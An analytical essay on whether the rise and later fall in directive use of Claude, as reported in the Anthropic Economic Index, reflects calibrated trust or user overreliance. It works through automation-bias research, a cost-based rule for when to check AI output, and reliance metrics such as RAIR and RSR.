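# Rising directive use of AI: calibrated trust or growing overreliance?

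## What was reported, and the two readings of it

Directive use of an AI system means handing it a whole task and taking back the result with little conversation in between. The term comes from the Anthropic Economic Index, a series of reports in which Anthropic tracks how people use its Claude models. In *The Anthropic Economic Index report*, Appel, McCrory and colleagues (2025) found that the directive share of conversations on Claude.ai, the company's consumer chat service, rose from 27% around the turn of 2025 to 39% in August 2025. The rise has two obvious readings: users may sensibly be delegating more because the models have become more reliable, or they may have stopped checking work that still needs it. Appel, Massenkoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Anthropic Economic Index report*, found that the share had fallen to 32% three months after August, so an explanation of the rise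 has to fit the fall as well.

### What the Index counts

The Index counts conversations rather than people, so heavy users weigh more than light ones, and an influx of new users can change the shares even if nobody changes their habits. The first report, *Which Economic Tasks are Performed with AI?* (Handa, Tamkin and colleagues, 2025), used seven-day snapshots of Claude.ai traffic from December 2024 and January 2025. It covered the Free and Pro plans and excluded business customers. The November 2025 sample consisted of one million conversations from the Free, Pro and Max plans, from 13 to 20 November. Claude classifies the conversations through a system called Clio, which gives the researchers only aggregate results.

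Claude assigns each conversation to one of five modes. Anthropic groups these into automation, which covers the modes aimed at getting a task done, and augmentation, which covers the collaborative ones. The examples below come from the first report.

| Mode | Group | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directive | Automation | The user gives a task and Claude completes it with minimal back-and-forth | "Format this technical documentation in Markdown" |
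| Feedback loop | Automation | Claude does the task, and the user reports back how it went | A user asks for help with a failing Python script, then returns with the next error |
| Task iteration | Augmentation | User and Claude refine a piece of work together | A user likes the draft of a marketing strategy but wants concrete metrics in it |
| Learning | Augmentation | The user wants information or an explanation | "Can you explain how neural networks work?" |
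| Validation | Augmentation | The user wants feedback on their own work | A user has written a database query and asks Claude to check the logic |

Two of these names can mislead readers who want to know whether users check Claude's work. In validation, Claude checks the user's work. This was the smallest category in the first report, and nearly all of it concerned translation. The feedback loop counts as automation, although the user in the example has clearly run the script and found a fault, so automated use can still involve checking. The boundary between the groups is also unclear in places. In its latest edition, Anthropic illustrates the feedback loop with a user who has an email edited and then asks for a more casual version, which looks much like task iteration.

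### The figures

| Sample | Directive | Automation | Augmentation |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 to January 2025 | 27% | 41% | 56% |
| August 2025 | 39% | 49% | 47% |
| November 2025 | 32% | 45% | 52% |

The two group shares do not add up to 100% because some conversations fit none of the five modes. For the first sample, Handa and colleagues originally gave 43% and 57%, which do add up to 100%. The August figure for augmentation is the November figure minus the five-point rise given in the January 2026 report.

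The growth in directive use up to August mainly displaced task iteration and learning, and it put automation ahead of augmentation for the first time. The model used for classification had changed between reports, but the rise persisted in a re-run with the older model and a check on the mix of tasks. Most of the rise had reversed by November, across a broad range of occupations, with task iteration increasing the most. In the January 2026 report, Appel and colleagues concluded that the August spike had overstated the pace of a trend that still pointed towards automation, since automation, at 45%, remained above its level of a year before. That is a fair reading, though three data points are not many for identifying a trend.

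The latest directive share that Anthropic has stated in the text of its reports is the 32% for November 2025. In a sample from 5 to 12 February 2026, Anthropic (2026) found that augmentation on Claude.ai had again risen slightly, through small increases in validation and learning, but gave no directive figure in the text. For the next edition, Anthropic rebuilt its data pipeline, which now samples continuously and pools ordinary chats with sessions in Cowork, a product for longer tasks that Claude carries out more independently. The main text of that edition gives no new directive share either, and Anthropic dates the last update of the Index to 26 June 2026.

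### Anthropic's explanations

In the September 2025 report, Appel and colleagues first suggested that directive use rose because models improved. If Claude anticipates what a user needs and produces good work on the first attempt, the user has less reason to ask for changes. They also suggested learning-by-doing, meaning that people grow confident in delegating whole tasks by delegating them. Later in the chapter, they named user trust in the technology and a change in the user base as other possible contributors. Newcomers with simple requests could raise the directive share even if established users carried on as before.

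Overreliance is not on the list. The paper mentions trust but does not examine whether that trust was warranted. It focuses on the labour market. If the rise only reflects more capable models widening the range of tasks AI can do, workers who perform those tasks risk displacement, whereas if it reflects learning, the workers who adapt best may see higher wages. Whether a user read the result before sending it on matters little to that analysis, but it matters a great deal to the quality of the work.

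In Anthropic's February 2026 data, people who had signed up at least six months earlier were much less likely to use Claude directively than newer users, and more likely to iterate with it. Anthropic acknowledged that this counted against its earlier hypothesis that automated use might be typical of experienced users. The comparison is between different people and leaves out those who gave up on Claude, so it does not show how one person's habits change over time, but it is still some evidence against the idea that practice leads to delegation.

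Appel and colleagues explained the November fall differently. During those months Anthropic had added file creation, persistent memory and a feature for customising workflows, which they thought might have encouraged more collaborative use. If product changes can move the directive share by several points in three months, some of the movement in either direction may be unrelated to trust.

### The two readings

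Trust is calibrated when it matches how reliable the system is at each kind of task. The case for calibrated trust starts with the time it takes to ask follow-up questions and reread answers carefully. When a model gets a certain kind of task right more often, the same check turns up fewer mistakes, and a user who keeps checking at the old rate is wasting effort. People with calibrated trust would delegate more as models improved, and they would keep their checks for work where mistakes remain likely or serious. On this view, a directive share that stayed flat through a year of better models would need explaining.

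Overreliance here means using AI output unchecked when its error rate and the stakes would justify a check. Users may fall into it because hardly any of them know the error rate for their task, and a wrong answer can read as fluently as a right one. After a run of good results, a person may stop checking without having learned where the failures are. Researchers use the term automation bias for the tendency to follow an automated aid instead of looking for and weighing evidence oneself.

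The volume of AI output may push in the same direction. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) estimate in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, a study of their own company, that even non-technical employees would need half their work week to read everything their Claude agents produce. Using agents inside an AI company is very different from chatting on Claude.ai, but in either setting people can leave output unread because they lack the time, whatever they think of its quality.

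Both readings accept that people hand over more whole tasks. They disagree about whether people unknowingly accept and use more wrong outputs than a reasonable weighing of effort against harm would allow. Both could also be right about different work. A programmer may have excellent reasons not to read through a script that will fail with an obvious error if it is wrong, but may have no good reason to trust the legal clause Claude drafted that afternoon. A single percentage for all of Claude.ai averages over such cases.

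### Trust, reliance and checking

Everyday talk of "trusting AI" adds to the difficulty because it mixes a belief with two kinds of behavior. Trust is the belief that the system will do the task well. *Verification Without Distrust* (Pyae, 2026) cites Lee and See's standard definition from automation research, which describes trust as an attitude of expecting an agent to help achieve one's goals in a situation of uncertainty. Reliance is using the output, with or without checking it. Checking is doing anything that could reveal an error in the output, whether inside the conversation (asking Claude for its source) or outside it (running the code, looking up the reference, asking a colleague).

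People's trust in AI often doesn't match how much they rely on it or how much they check its answers. The students interviewed for *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026) considered human teaching staff more credible but relied more on AI, for reasons related to the social side of asking for help. Among 153 frequent chatbot users, mostly students, Pyae found no detectable link between how much they said they trusted a chatbot's answers and how consistently they said they double-checked them. A small convenience sample of self-reports can't settle the matter, but the finding is plausible, since some people check out of habit even when they expect no errors, and others have doubts but lack the time to check.

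So measuring one of these does not measure the others. *Trust and Reliance in XAI* (2022), a paper on explainable AI, warns against inferring reliance from a trust questionnaire, or trust from observed reliance, because workload, self-confidence and the risks of the task also affect whether people rely on a system. Observed reliance also does not show whether relying was wise. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) points out that a person may accept an AI's suggestion simply because it matches the answer they already had, which may be wrong.

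A directive conversation is weaker evidence than any of these measurements because it shows only that someone delegated a task, not that they used the result.

### Why the directive share fits both readings

Claude assigns the label from the transcript alone. Handa and colleagues acknowledged that they could not observe whether users copied code into a development environment, edited a text afterwards or checked a claim against another source. Anyone who works from chat records faces the same limit. In *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, Biswas and Lin (2026) sorted hundreds of thousands of user replies into accepting, checking and challenging, and they state that their labels capture visible acts, not private trust. A user who verifies an answer elsewhere, finds it correct and moves on counts as accepting.

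The gap is lopsided, because a check that finds a fault often sends the user back to the chat, while a check that finds nothing leaves no trace there. Some invented numbers show what this does to the directive share. Suppose that people ask Claude for short scripts. A share *e* of the scripts is faulty, and a share *c* of users test what they get, regardless of whether it happens to be faulty. Anyone whose test fails returns with the error message, which makes the conversation a feedback loop; everyone else leaves, and the conversation is directive. Then

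directive share = 1 − *c* × *e*

uncaught errors, as a share of all scripts = (1 − *c*) × *e*

If 40% of scripts are faulty and every user tests, the directive share is 60% and no error gets through. If the model then improves until only 25% of scripts are faulty, and everyone still tests, the directive share rises to 75% and still no error gets through. The share also rises to 75% if the model stays the same but the proportion of users who test falls to 62.5%, but then 15% of all scripts are faulty ones that somebody is using. The first change is calibrated trust at its best, because users test as much as before, and the second is plain overreliance, yet the Index would report the same figure for both. A fall in the share is just as ambiguous, because users may have begun to test more or may have brought harder problems on which Claude fails more often.

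In real conversations, people also come back because they dislike the tone or have thought of something else they want, which further weakens the connection between the directive share and checking.

A directive conversation does not necessarily mean that the user has surrendered judgment. The September 2025 report announced the rise in directive use with the words "Users are entrusting Claude with more autonomy", but in the January 2026 report Appel and colleagues measured autonomy separately, as the degree to which users leave decisions to Claude. Their example "Translate this paragraph into French" is highly directive but leaves Claude little to decide, because the original paragraph largely determines the translation. In the latest edition, translations and calculations are among the outputs with the lowest autonomy, while apps, games and presentations are among those with the highest.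 Directive use and autonomy can also move in opposite directions. Between November 2025 and February 2026, augmentation rose slightly on Claude.ai, and so did the autonomy that users gave Claude.

Output still needs checking when autonomy is low. A user who knows French can check the translated paragraph by reading it in half a minute, and has no reason to write back if it is good. A user who knows no French cannot check it that way and may send it to a customer as it is. Both conversations are directive, with one request and one answer.

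## When less checking is rational and when it is not

Whether someone should read Claude's French translation before sending it depends on how often Claude mistranslates, whether they would notice an error, how much harm an error would do, and how long the reading would take. Researchers studied the same trade-off in pilots, ships' crews and plant operators long before chatbots, and found it hard to say how much checking is enough.

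### Overreliance needs a standard

In a review of how people use automation, Parasuraman and Riley (1997) call overreliance "misuse" and say it can lead to monitoring failures or biased decisions. They call the neglect of automation that would have helped "disuse", and attribute it mostly to false alarms. Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in automation*, give examples of both. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty failed to intervene when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. Operators in some paper mills rejected automated controllers and missed out on their benefits.

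Misuse is easy to recognise after a ship has run aground, but it is harder to say how often a crew should check its position while the system is working. Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki argued in *Attention and Complacency* (2000) that an observer can call operators complacent only after working out the optimal rate of monitoring and showing that they fell below it. A missed failure doesn't prove complacency, because someone who divides their attention among several instruments as well as possible will still sometimes be looking at the wrong one. To call that person complacent is "to blame the operator for failure to detect signals", they wrote, when the real fault may lie in the design of the system (quoted in *Complacency*, an article by the aviation consultancy Aerossurance).

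Some later researchers have written this standard into the definition. Merritt, Ako-Brew and colleagues (2019), in *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, define complacency as sub-optimal monitoring, so anyone who uses the word has to say what optimal monitoring would be. *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* does this for a flight simulation with several tasks, one of them automated, by assigning a penalty to each way of dividing attention. In that model, the best strategy was the same however reliable the automation was. Participants with constant, highly reliable automation monitored it in a way that incurred a higher penalty than other participants did, but they became more efficient over time, which is not what one would expect if they were becoming complacent. Any such benchmark depends on the penalties the analyst chooses, and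 with penalties that fit a chatbot user's situation, the best strategy depends heavily on reliability.

### The checking rule

For a single piece of AI output that a user intends to use, let *p* be the probability that it contains an error, *d* the probability that a check catches the error if there is one, *L* the loss, in minutes, if the user uses the faulty output, and *c* the time the check takes, also in minutes. (In the earlier example about scripts, *c* stood for a share of users.)

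A user who skips the check loses *L* whenever there is an error, so the expected cost is *p* × *L*. A user who checks always pays *c*, and still loses *L* when there is an error that the check misses, so the expected cost is *c* + *p* × (1 − *d*) × *L*. Checking is the cheaper choice when the second sum is smaller than the first, which simplifies to

*p* × *d* × *L* > *c*

The left-hand side is the average loss a check prevents. Suppose a check takes 3 minutes and catches 80% of errors, and an uncaught error wastes an hour. Checking then saves time on average when *p* is above 3 / (0.8 × 60), or 6.25%.

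| Error rate | Expected cost with a check | Expected cost without | Cheaper choice | Uncaught errors under that choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3.6 min | 3.0 min | Skip the check | 5% |
| 10% | 4.2 min | 6.0 min | Check | 2% |
| 15% | 4.8 min | 9.0 min | Check | 3% |

In this example, if a new model cuts the error rate from 10% to 5%, a rational user stops checking, and uncaught errors rise from 2% to 5% of outputs. Without checking, the user would have fewer uncaught errors than before only if the error rate fell below 2%. The user is still better off at 5%, because the expected time lost per output falls from 4.2 minutes to 3.0. A rise in uncaught errors therefore does not by itself prove overreliance.

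Suppose another user believes the error rate is 5% when it is really 15%. She also skips the check, and her conversations with the AI look just like those of the user who is right. But she loses 9.0 minutes per output, when checking would have reduced the loss to 4.8. To tell the two users apart, a researcher has to know the true error rate for their tasks, which watching the users won't reveal.

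Skipping a needed check can waste more time than making a needless one. At an error rate of 5%, checking wastes 0.6 minutes per output, and no needless check can waste more than the 3 minutes it takes. Failing to check at 15% loses 4.2 minutes per output, and that loss grows with the error rate and the stakes. A user who thinks that 5% and 15% are equally likely should therefore check, since their average of 10% is above the threshold.

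The error rate above which checking is worthwhile depends heavily on the stakes. If an uncaught error loses the user ten hours instead of one, checking saves time on average at any error rate above 0.625%. If it loses them ten minutes, checking saves time only above 37.5%.

Checks also vary in thoroughness. Suppose a user can skim the output in half a minute and catch 30% of errors. At an error rate of 10%, the expected time lost is 4.7 minutes with skimming and 4.2 with the thorough check, so the thorough check is still the best choice. At 5%, the expected loss with skimming falls to 2.6 minutes, which is less than with either the thorough check or no check. As a model improves, a sensible user may well switch from careful reading to skimming before giving up checks entirely. Researchers who counted only careful reading would mistake this switch for a collapse in checking.

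The rule also explains some unchecked work that looks reckless. A user who knows no French will catch almost no errors by reading the translation, so *d* is close to zero and reading is never worth the effort, however high the stakes. The user can still choose a check that takes more effort but works, such as asking a colleague who speaks French, or not use Claude for that letter. The rule doesn't cover this last option, because it assumes that the user will use the output unless a check turns up an error. It also assumes that a check never flags good output as wrong and that fixing an error takes no effort. Relaxing either assumption makes checking somewhat less worthwhile.

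Checking takes time the user could spend on other tasks. Parasuraman and Manzey's *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010), a review of earlier experiments, concludes that complacency occurs when other tasks compete with the automated one for a person's attention. A busy person has a higher *c*, so under the rule they should monitor somewhat less when their workload is heavy. This is complacency in Moray and Inagaki's sense only if monitoring falls further than the workload justifies.

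### Calibration and resolution

A user who believes a system's error rate is 5% when it is really 15% has badly calibrated trust. Lee and See call this overtrust, and they use distrust for the opposite case, in which a person trusts a system less than its capabilities warrant. Resolution is a related property: how precisely trust distinguishes between levels of capability. If a system is very good at some tasks and poor at others, but a person trusts it about equally on all of them, that person's trust has poor resolution.

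Lee and See add two kinds of specificity. Trust has high functional specificity when it attaches to particular functions of a system instead of the whole system, and high temporal specificity when it changes as the system's capability changes from moment to moment. Both matter for chatbots because people use the same text box for very different tasks and companies replace the underlying model every few months. A user whose trust has low temporal specificity keeps acting on last year's error rate, which wastes time if the model has improved at the task and does harm if it has become worse.

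The checking rule applies to the error rate for the specific output. Someone who knows only the average error rate will check everything if it is above the threshold, wasting effort on safe tasks, or check nothing if it is below, missing errors on risky ones. People whose trust is well calibrated overall can therefore still make many bad choices about what to check.

Poor calibration can be harmless. A user who estimates the error rate at 1% when it is 5% is still right to skip the check. One who estimates it at 5% when it is 7% wrongly skips the check, but loses only about 20 seconds per output. Surveys that find people overestimating an AI's accuracy therefore don't show whether the mistake does them any harm.

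A trusting disposition is also a poor guide to whether someone relies too much on automation. Lee and See cite an experiment in which people who scored high on a questionnaire about complacency detected 53.4% of an automated system's failures, while low scorers detected 18.7%. They suggest that trusting people may be better at adjusting their trust to what the system can do. If so, the groups differ in resolution, meaning how closely their trust follows changes in the system's capability, which a questionnaire about general trust would not measure.

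### How researchers score appropriate reliance

According to *In Search of Verifiability* (2023), the literature has not settled on a definition of appropriate reliance, but a common one is that people agree with the AI when it is right and disagree when it is wrong. By that definition, a user who rationally skips checks when the AI's error rate is 5% relies inappropriately one time in twenty. Whether the user relied appropriately depends on whether the AI turned out to be right, which the user didn't know when deciding.

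*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) points out that the usual definition also leads to contradictions. In many experiments, people with AI advice do worse than the AI alone, which suggests they should follow the advice more often. Yet when researchers apply that definition to the same data, they often find that most of the loss came from accepting wrong advice, which suggests people should follow it less.

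Guo and colleagues separate how often a person follows the AI from how well the person chooses when to follow it. In their setting, people form their own answer, see the AI's answer and then choose between them. The reliance level is the share of disagreements in which the person goes with the AI. A person over-relies if this share is higher than a rational decision-maker's would be with the same information, and under-relies if it is lower.

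To illustrate the method, suppose Ana and Ben each disagree with an AI on 100 questions. In each case, the AI is right on 70 and the person is right on the other 30. Always following the AI would score 70, and always following oneself would score 30. Guo and colleagues call the higher of these two scores the rational baseline. If the questions contain enough information for a perfect judge to tell who is right every time, the rational benchmark is 100. The 30-point difference between the benchmark and the baseline is the most that anyone can gain by combining human and AI answers.

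Ana follows the AI on 70 questions, the same number it gets right, but she picks them at random. She gets 49 of those right, plus 9 of the 30 on which she keeps her own answer, so she scores 58. Ben follows the AI on 90 questions, including all 70 that it gets right. His own answers on the other 10 are all correct, so he scores 80.

Guo and colleagues then calculate the best score a person could have reached by following the AI exactly as often as that person did. The reliance loss is the benchmark minus this score. The discrimination loss, which comes from following the AI on the wrong questions, is this score minus the person's actual score. Both are expressed as fractions of the 30 points that could be gained.

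| | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Times she or he follows the AI | 70 | 90 |
| Actual score | 58 | 80 |
| Best possible score at that reliance level | 100 | 80 |
| Reliance loss | 0 | 20/30 = 0.67 |
| Discrimination loss | 42/30 = 1.4 | 0 |
| Switches to the AI's answer when it is right (RAIR) | 70% | 100% |
| Keeps own answer when it is right (RSR) | 30% | 33% |

Ben does much better than Ana, even though he over-relies on the AI and she does not. Ana does worse because she can't tell the AI's good answers from its bad ones. Half of her mistakes came from accepting its wrong answers, but she would still have scored higher by accepting every answer the AI gave.

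Guo and colleagues found a similar pattern in real data when they reanalysed an experiment by Bansal and colleagues. Participants had answered multiple-choice questions from the American law school admission test with help from an AI about as accurate as they were. They followed the AI more often than was ideal, and Bansal and colleagues had suspected that overreliance was why explanations failed to help. But the excess reliance lowered participants' performance very little. Most of their loss relative to the benchmark came from accepting the AI's advice on the wrong questions. Guo and colleagues' method tends to set that benchmark too high, which would inflate the total loss, but they report that a more cautious estimate confirmed their conclusions.

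They also reanalyzed a second experiment, in which Lai and Tan had asked people to tell genuine hotel reviews from deceptive ones. The AI was consistently better at this than the participants, and even a perfectly rational person would have gained almost nothing by combining their own judgment with the AI's. When a model is that much better than its user, checking has to draw on something other than the user's judgment, such as an outside source or a test that fails if the answer is wrong.

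The last two rows of the table show a scoring method by Schemmer, Kuehl and colleagues, from *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (2023). *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) reproduces its formulas. Relative AI reliance (RAIR) is how often a person switches to the correct answer when they were initially wrong and the AI was right. Relative self-reliance (RSR) is how often a person stays with the correct answer when they were initially right and the AI was wrong. Ideally both are 100%. The method leaves out cases in which the person and the AI agreed from the start because, as *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) explains, agreement does not clearly show reliance. Simpler measures, such as the fraction of final decisions that match the AI's, include these cases.

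RAIR and RSR have to be read together. If someone follows the AI in the same share of disagreements whether or not it is right, their RAIR equals that share and their RSR equals the remainder, so the two add up to 100%, as Ana's do. Ben's add up to 133%, and the excess reflects his ability to tell good answers from bad. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024), which applies these measures to advice from large language models, also divides the rate at which people follow correct advice by the rate at which they follow wrong advice. Someone who can't tell good advice from bad gets a ratio of 1, however often they follow the AI. Ana's ratio is 1 and Ben's is 1.5.

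If an intervention raises RAIR or RSR at the expense of the other, it may only have made people more or less willing to follow the AI. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), participants whose explanations included examples had a higher RAIR than those whose explanations only listed features, but a lower RSR than those who got no explanation. The comparison groups differ, so the two results can't be added together, but they look more like greater willingness to follow the AI than better judgment. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised the overall rate of appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another, but participants got no better at telling correct advice from incorrect. They overrode 40.0% of the wrong advice without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference too small to distinguish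 from chance. The overall rate can rise without better judgment whenever the advice is usually right, because following it more often adds more right answers than wrong ones.

These measures only work if people have their own answer before they see the AI's. Someone who asks Claude for a 300-line script has no script of their own to compare it with or switch from. To study delegated work, a researcher would have to find out which outputs people check and how many errors remain in the ones they don't. In this setting, someone with Ana's problem checks as much as they should, but checks the wrong things.

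### Losses that fall on other people

The checking rule treats *L* as the user's own loss, but often most of it falls on someone else, such as a client who acts on bad advice or a colleague who has to find the bug. Suppose an uncaught error wastes 20 minutes of the user's time and 40 of a client's. The user's own threshold for checking is then 3 / (0.8 × 20), or 18.75%. At an error rate of 10%, she skips the check because she expects to lose 2.0 minutes that way and 3.4 if she checks. But skipping it raises the client's expected loss from 0.8 minutes to 4.0, and their combined expected loss from 4.2 to 6.0.

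Although this user knows exactly how reliable the model is, she is still overrelying on it if we count harm to other people, as we should. Better information about the model's accuracy would not change what she does, but liability might, as might a professional rule that she must read what she signs.

At work, this split is often between employee and employer. Each check puts an employee who is behind on a quota further behind, while the employer or its customers bear much of the loss from errors. Parasuraman and Riley call it "abuse" when designers and managers introduce automation without due regard for its effects on human performance, and they note that this can promote both misuse and disuse. A manager who leaves no time for reading in effect raises *c* for the whole team. Calling the team complacent would be the kind of blame that Moray and Inagaki objected to.

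A second reviewer doesn't necessarily help. Suppose a colleague will also look at the output and independently catch 80% of the errors that reach her. The first user's check is then useful only for errors the colleague would miss, so the threshold rises to about 31%, even if the user cares about the full 60 minutes. If the colleague reasons the same way about the first user, each may leave the check to the other, and at an error rate of 10%, nobody does a check that would have been worth doing.

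### Users who never find out the error rate

Some people skip checks because they don't know the risk, and others because they know it and accept it. In a 2012 conference paper that Aerossurance summarises, Gemma Innes-Jones proposed that accident investigators replace the word "complacency" with this distinction between perceiving a risk and tolerating it. The user who leaves her client to bear the loss tolerates the risk, while a user who never checks may have no way of perceiving it.

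Such a user learns only about errors that become obvious without checking, as when a script crashes or a customer complains. If the true error rate is 15% and a third of the errors become obvious this way, she sees errors in 5% of outputs. She could therefore form the false belief from the worked example even while paying close attention to her own experience. Since 5% is below the threshold, she keeps skipping the checks that would correct her belief. The problem should be worst where errors are hard to notice, like a wrong figure in a summary, which can go undetected for months.

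Aerossurance recounts a near miss on the railway near Doncaster in May 2015 that follows the same pattern. A team of track workers had walked back from their work site along a line still open to trains without incident, and they assumed it would be fine to do so again after lunch. They took the first walk as evidence that there was no danger, though one safe trip showed very little about the risk.

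People who haven't observed how well a system performs rely on other sources to decide whether to trust it. Lee and See describe three bases of trust in automation: its performance, the process by which it works, and the purpose its designers intended. They also note that people draw on reputation and gossip. A chatbot user who never checks answers has seen little of the model's true performance and probably doesn't understand its process, so they are left to judge it by its reputation and the confident tone of its answers.

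Spot checks can help users correct a wrong estimate of the error rate, because each check provides evidence about future outputs as well as the one at hand. If the user who believes the error rate is 5% checks 20 outputs and is right, she spends 12 minutes more overall than if she had left them unchecked. If the true rate is 15%, she saves 84 minutes on those 20 outputs, not counting the later benefit of a better estimate. The results may be unclear, though, because at 15% she would find between two and three errors on average but would still have about an 8% chance of finding none.

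Spot checks hardly work for errors that are rare but serious. When an uncaught error wastes ten hours, checking saves time on average only if the error rate is above 0.625%. At that rate, a user would need 200 checks, or ten hours of checking, to catch a single error on average. She can't learn from personal experience whether the model is safe enough to leave unchecked. She needs published measurements for her kind of task, and without them she has good reason to check every time.

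People with calibrated trust would therefore rarely stop checking a task permanently. They would still check an occasional output, especially after the model changes, unless errors in that task are obvious without checking or someone else measures the error rate.

### What to look for

Both calibrated trust and growing overreliance would lead people to check less after a model improves, so a drop in checking is a poor test of which is happening. It is informative only if researchers can see whether people check less on just the tasks that improved or on everything. A model that gets worse at something is a better test, because people with calibrated trust would start checking again. Even they would need time to notice, especially where errors are hard to spot, so a delay of a few days would be weak evidence of overreliance.

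| What varies | If trust is calibrated | If users overrely |
|---|---|---|
| The task | Users check most where errors are common and a check can catch them, and least where errors are rare or show themselves | Users check all tasks about equally, or go by how polished the output looks; uncaught errors gather where they are common and quiet |
| The stakes | At the same error rate, users check more when an error would cost more, to themselves or to others | Checking changes little with the stakes, or follows only the user's own losses |
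| The model improves | Users check less, or more lightly, on the tasks that improved and carry on as before elsewhere; uncaught errors may rise, but the total cost of errors and checks falls | Users check less on everything, including tasks with the same error rate as before, where the total cost rises |
| The model gets worse | Users check more on the affected tasks once spot checks or visible failures reveal the change | Users go on checking as little as before until something goes badly wrong; uncaught errors rise in step with the error rate |

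## What usage records show about the rise

The directive share could have risen without anyone trusting Claude more or checking it less. Between the first sample and August 2025, Anthropic changed the model that labels the conversations, added features to Claude.ai and attracted new kinds of users. Calibrated trust and overreliance are possible explanations only for the part of the rise that these changes don't explain.

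### A change of classifier

Claude Sonnet 3.7 labelled Anthropic's sample from February and March 2025, and Claude Sonnet 4 labelled the one from August. To test the effect of this switch, Appel and colleagues had the older model label the August conversations too. It classed 45% of them as automated, while the newer model classed 49%. Automation had been 41% in the first sample, so it rose by four points using the older model's August labels and by eight using the newer model's. Up to half of the rise may therefore come from the change of classifier. Appel and colleagues report that directive use still rose significantly under the older model, but they give only the total for automation, so it is unclear how much of the twelve-point rise in directive use would remain.

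The definition of directive use allows such differences, since two careful readers could disagree about whether one follow-up question still counts as minimal back-and-forth.

Anthropic switched classifiers again for the November sample, to Claude Sonnet 4.5. In the January 2026 report, Appel and colleagues note that different models can produce different labels but that the effects tend to be modest. Even modest effects matter here, because automation fell by four points between August and November, the same as the gap between the two classifiers on the August data.

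### New features and new users

Anthropic added web search to Claude in March 2025 and a Research mode in April. Both suit one-shot requests, because Claude can look up what it needs instead of asking the user. The tasks that most obviously depend on these features grew from almost nothing. Searching electronic sources rose from 0.03% to 0.49% of conversations, and internet-based research from 0.003% to 0.27%. Together these gains could explain at most about 0.7 points of the 12-point rise in directive use, even if every added conversation was directive and replaced one that was not. Adding the growth in instructional materials and multimedia documents, which Appel and colleagues tentatively link to educators and to Claude's tool for building documents and apps, raises the limit to about 2.4 points.

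That limit applies only to new tasks, but features can also change how people use Claude for existing ones. For example, a student who used to ask five questions about a topic may now ask for one report on it.

In the latest edition of the Index, Anthropic (2026) shows that the product can strongly affect how people use Claude. When people produce a blog post or article, the median conversation in ordinary chat or Cowork has 13 rounds of back-and-forth, while the median session in Claude Code, the company's coding agent, has one human prompt. Claude also had more autonomy overall in Claude Code, by 0.37 points on a five-point scale, and about two-thirds of that gap came from people delegating more on the same tasks. Claude Code users choose the strongest models more often, but the gap was still 0.26 points among sessions using Sonnet models. Anthropic concludes that the product probably matters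 more than the model. People who write blog posts in a coding tool are an unusual group, so the users may account for some of the difference. Still, the difference between products is large enough that a change to the chat interface could plausibly move the directive share by a few percentage points.

New users could also have raised the directive share. In Anthropic's February 2026 data, people with accounts at least six months old were 8.7 percentage points less likely than newer users to hand Claude a whole task, according to The Decoder. At that gap, an increase in newcomers' share of conversations from 40% to 60% would raise the directive share by 1.7 points (0.2 × 8.7). Even a complete switch from established users to newcomers would add only 8.7 points, less than the actual rise. The gap may have been wider in 2025, and account age is a crude way to describe a user. But on these figures,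 established users probably changed their behaviour too, unless the classifier accounts for the rest of the rise.

Some of the traffic may not come from ordinary users. Utah had the highest use per person of any US state in August, and Appel and colleagues found that a notable fraction of it looked like coordinated abuse, with a much higher directive score than average. They believe this did not drive their results, and Utah's small share of the sample supports that view. The state contributed about 8,300 of the million conversations, so even if all of them were directive, they would raise the overall share by only about half a point. Similar traffic from elsewhere may have gone unnoticed.

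### What the check on occupations leaves open

The mix of tasks also changed between samples, with educational tasks becoming more common and business tasks less so. If people tend to delegate the kinds of task that grew, the directive share would rise without anyone changing how they handle a given task. Appel and colleagues checked for this and found the shift toward directive use across a wide range of occupational categories, which they took as a sign of "genuine changes in how people interact with Claude".

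The check rules out the simplest version of the problem, in which one growing occupation pulls up the average. The rise could still come from a classifier that labels more conversations directive regardless of topic, or from newcomers who bring simple requests in every field. The check also can't detect a change in difficulty within a category. Appel and colleagues note in the January 2026 report that a "debugging" task could mean fixing a small error in one function or reworking a whole codebase. If people brought more small errors and fewer codebases to rework, directive use would rise within programming even if everyone handled each kind of job the same way as before.

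A rise in directive use across many occupations looks slightly more like overreliance, since calibrated trust would follow the model's improvement on each task. But models were getting better at most kinds of work during those months, so calibrated trust could also produce a broad rise, and the rise could still be much larger in some occupations than in others. A more informative test would compare the size of the rise in each occupation with the model's improvement at that occupation's tasks.

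### Evidence that the models improved

The best evidence in the usage records that models have improved comes from programming. Between the first sample and August 2025, creating new code rose from 4.1% to 8.6% of conversations, while debugging and error correction fell from 16.1% to 13.3%. Appel and colleagues suggest that models may have become more reliable, so users could spend less time fixing code and more time creating it.

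The task labels are too rough to support this firmly. A single task, "write new programs or modify existing programs", accounts for 3.4 points of the 4.5-point rise in code creation, and it includes changing old code as well as writing new code. Within debugging, two labels describe the same job of modifying software to correct errors, but one rose from 2.5% to 3.8% while the other fell from 4.8% to 2.7%. The classifier was probably sorting similar conversations differently. Another debugging task, diagnosing and troubleshooting hardware and software problems, became more common.

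A fall in debugging is ambiguous in the same way as a rise in directive use. People ask Claude to fix only the faults they know about, so debugging will fall if Claude writes fewer faulty programs or if users notice fewer of the faults. The first explanation is more likely for code than for work such as legal drafting, because users can easily tell when a program crashes. Both explanations remain possible for code that runs but gives a wrong result. Some debugging may also have moved to Claude Code, where a programmer can have the agent run and repair the program without returning to the chat.

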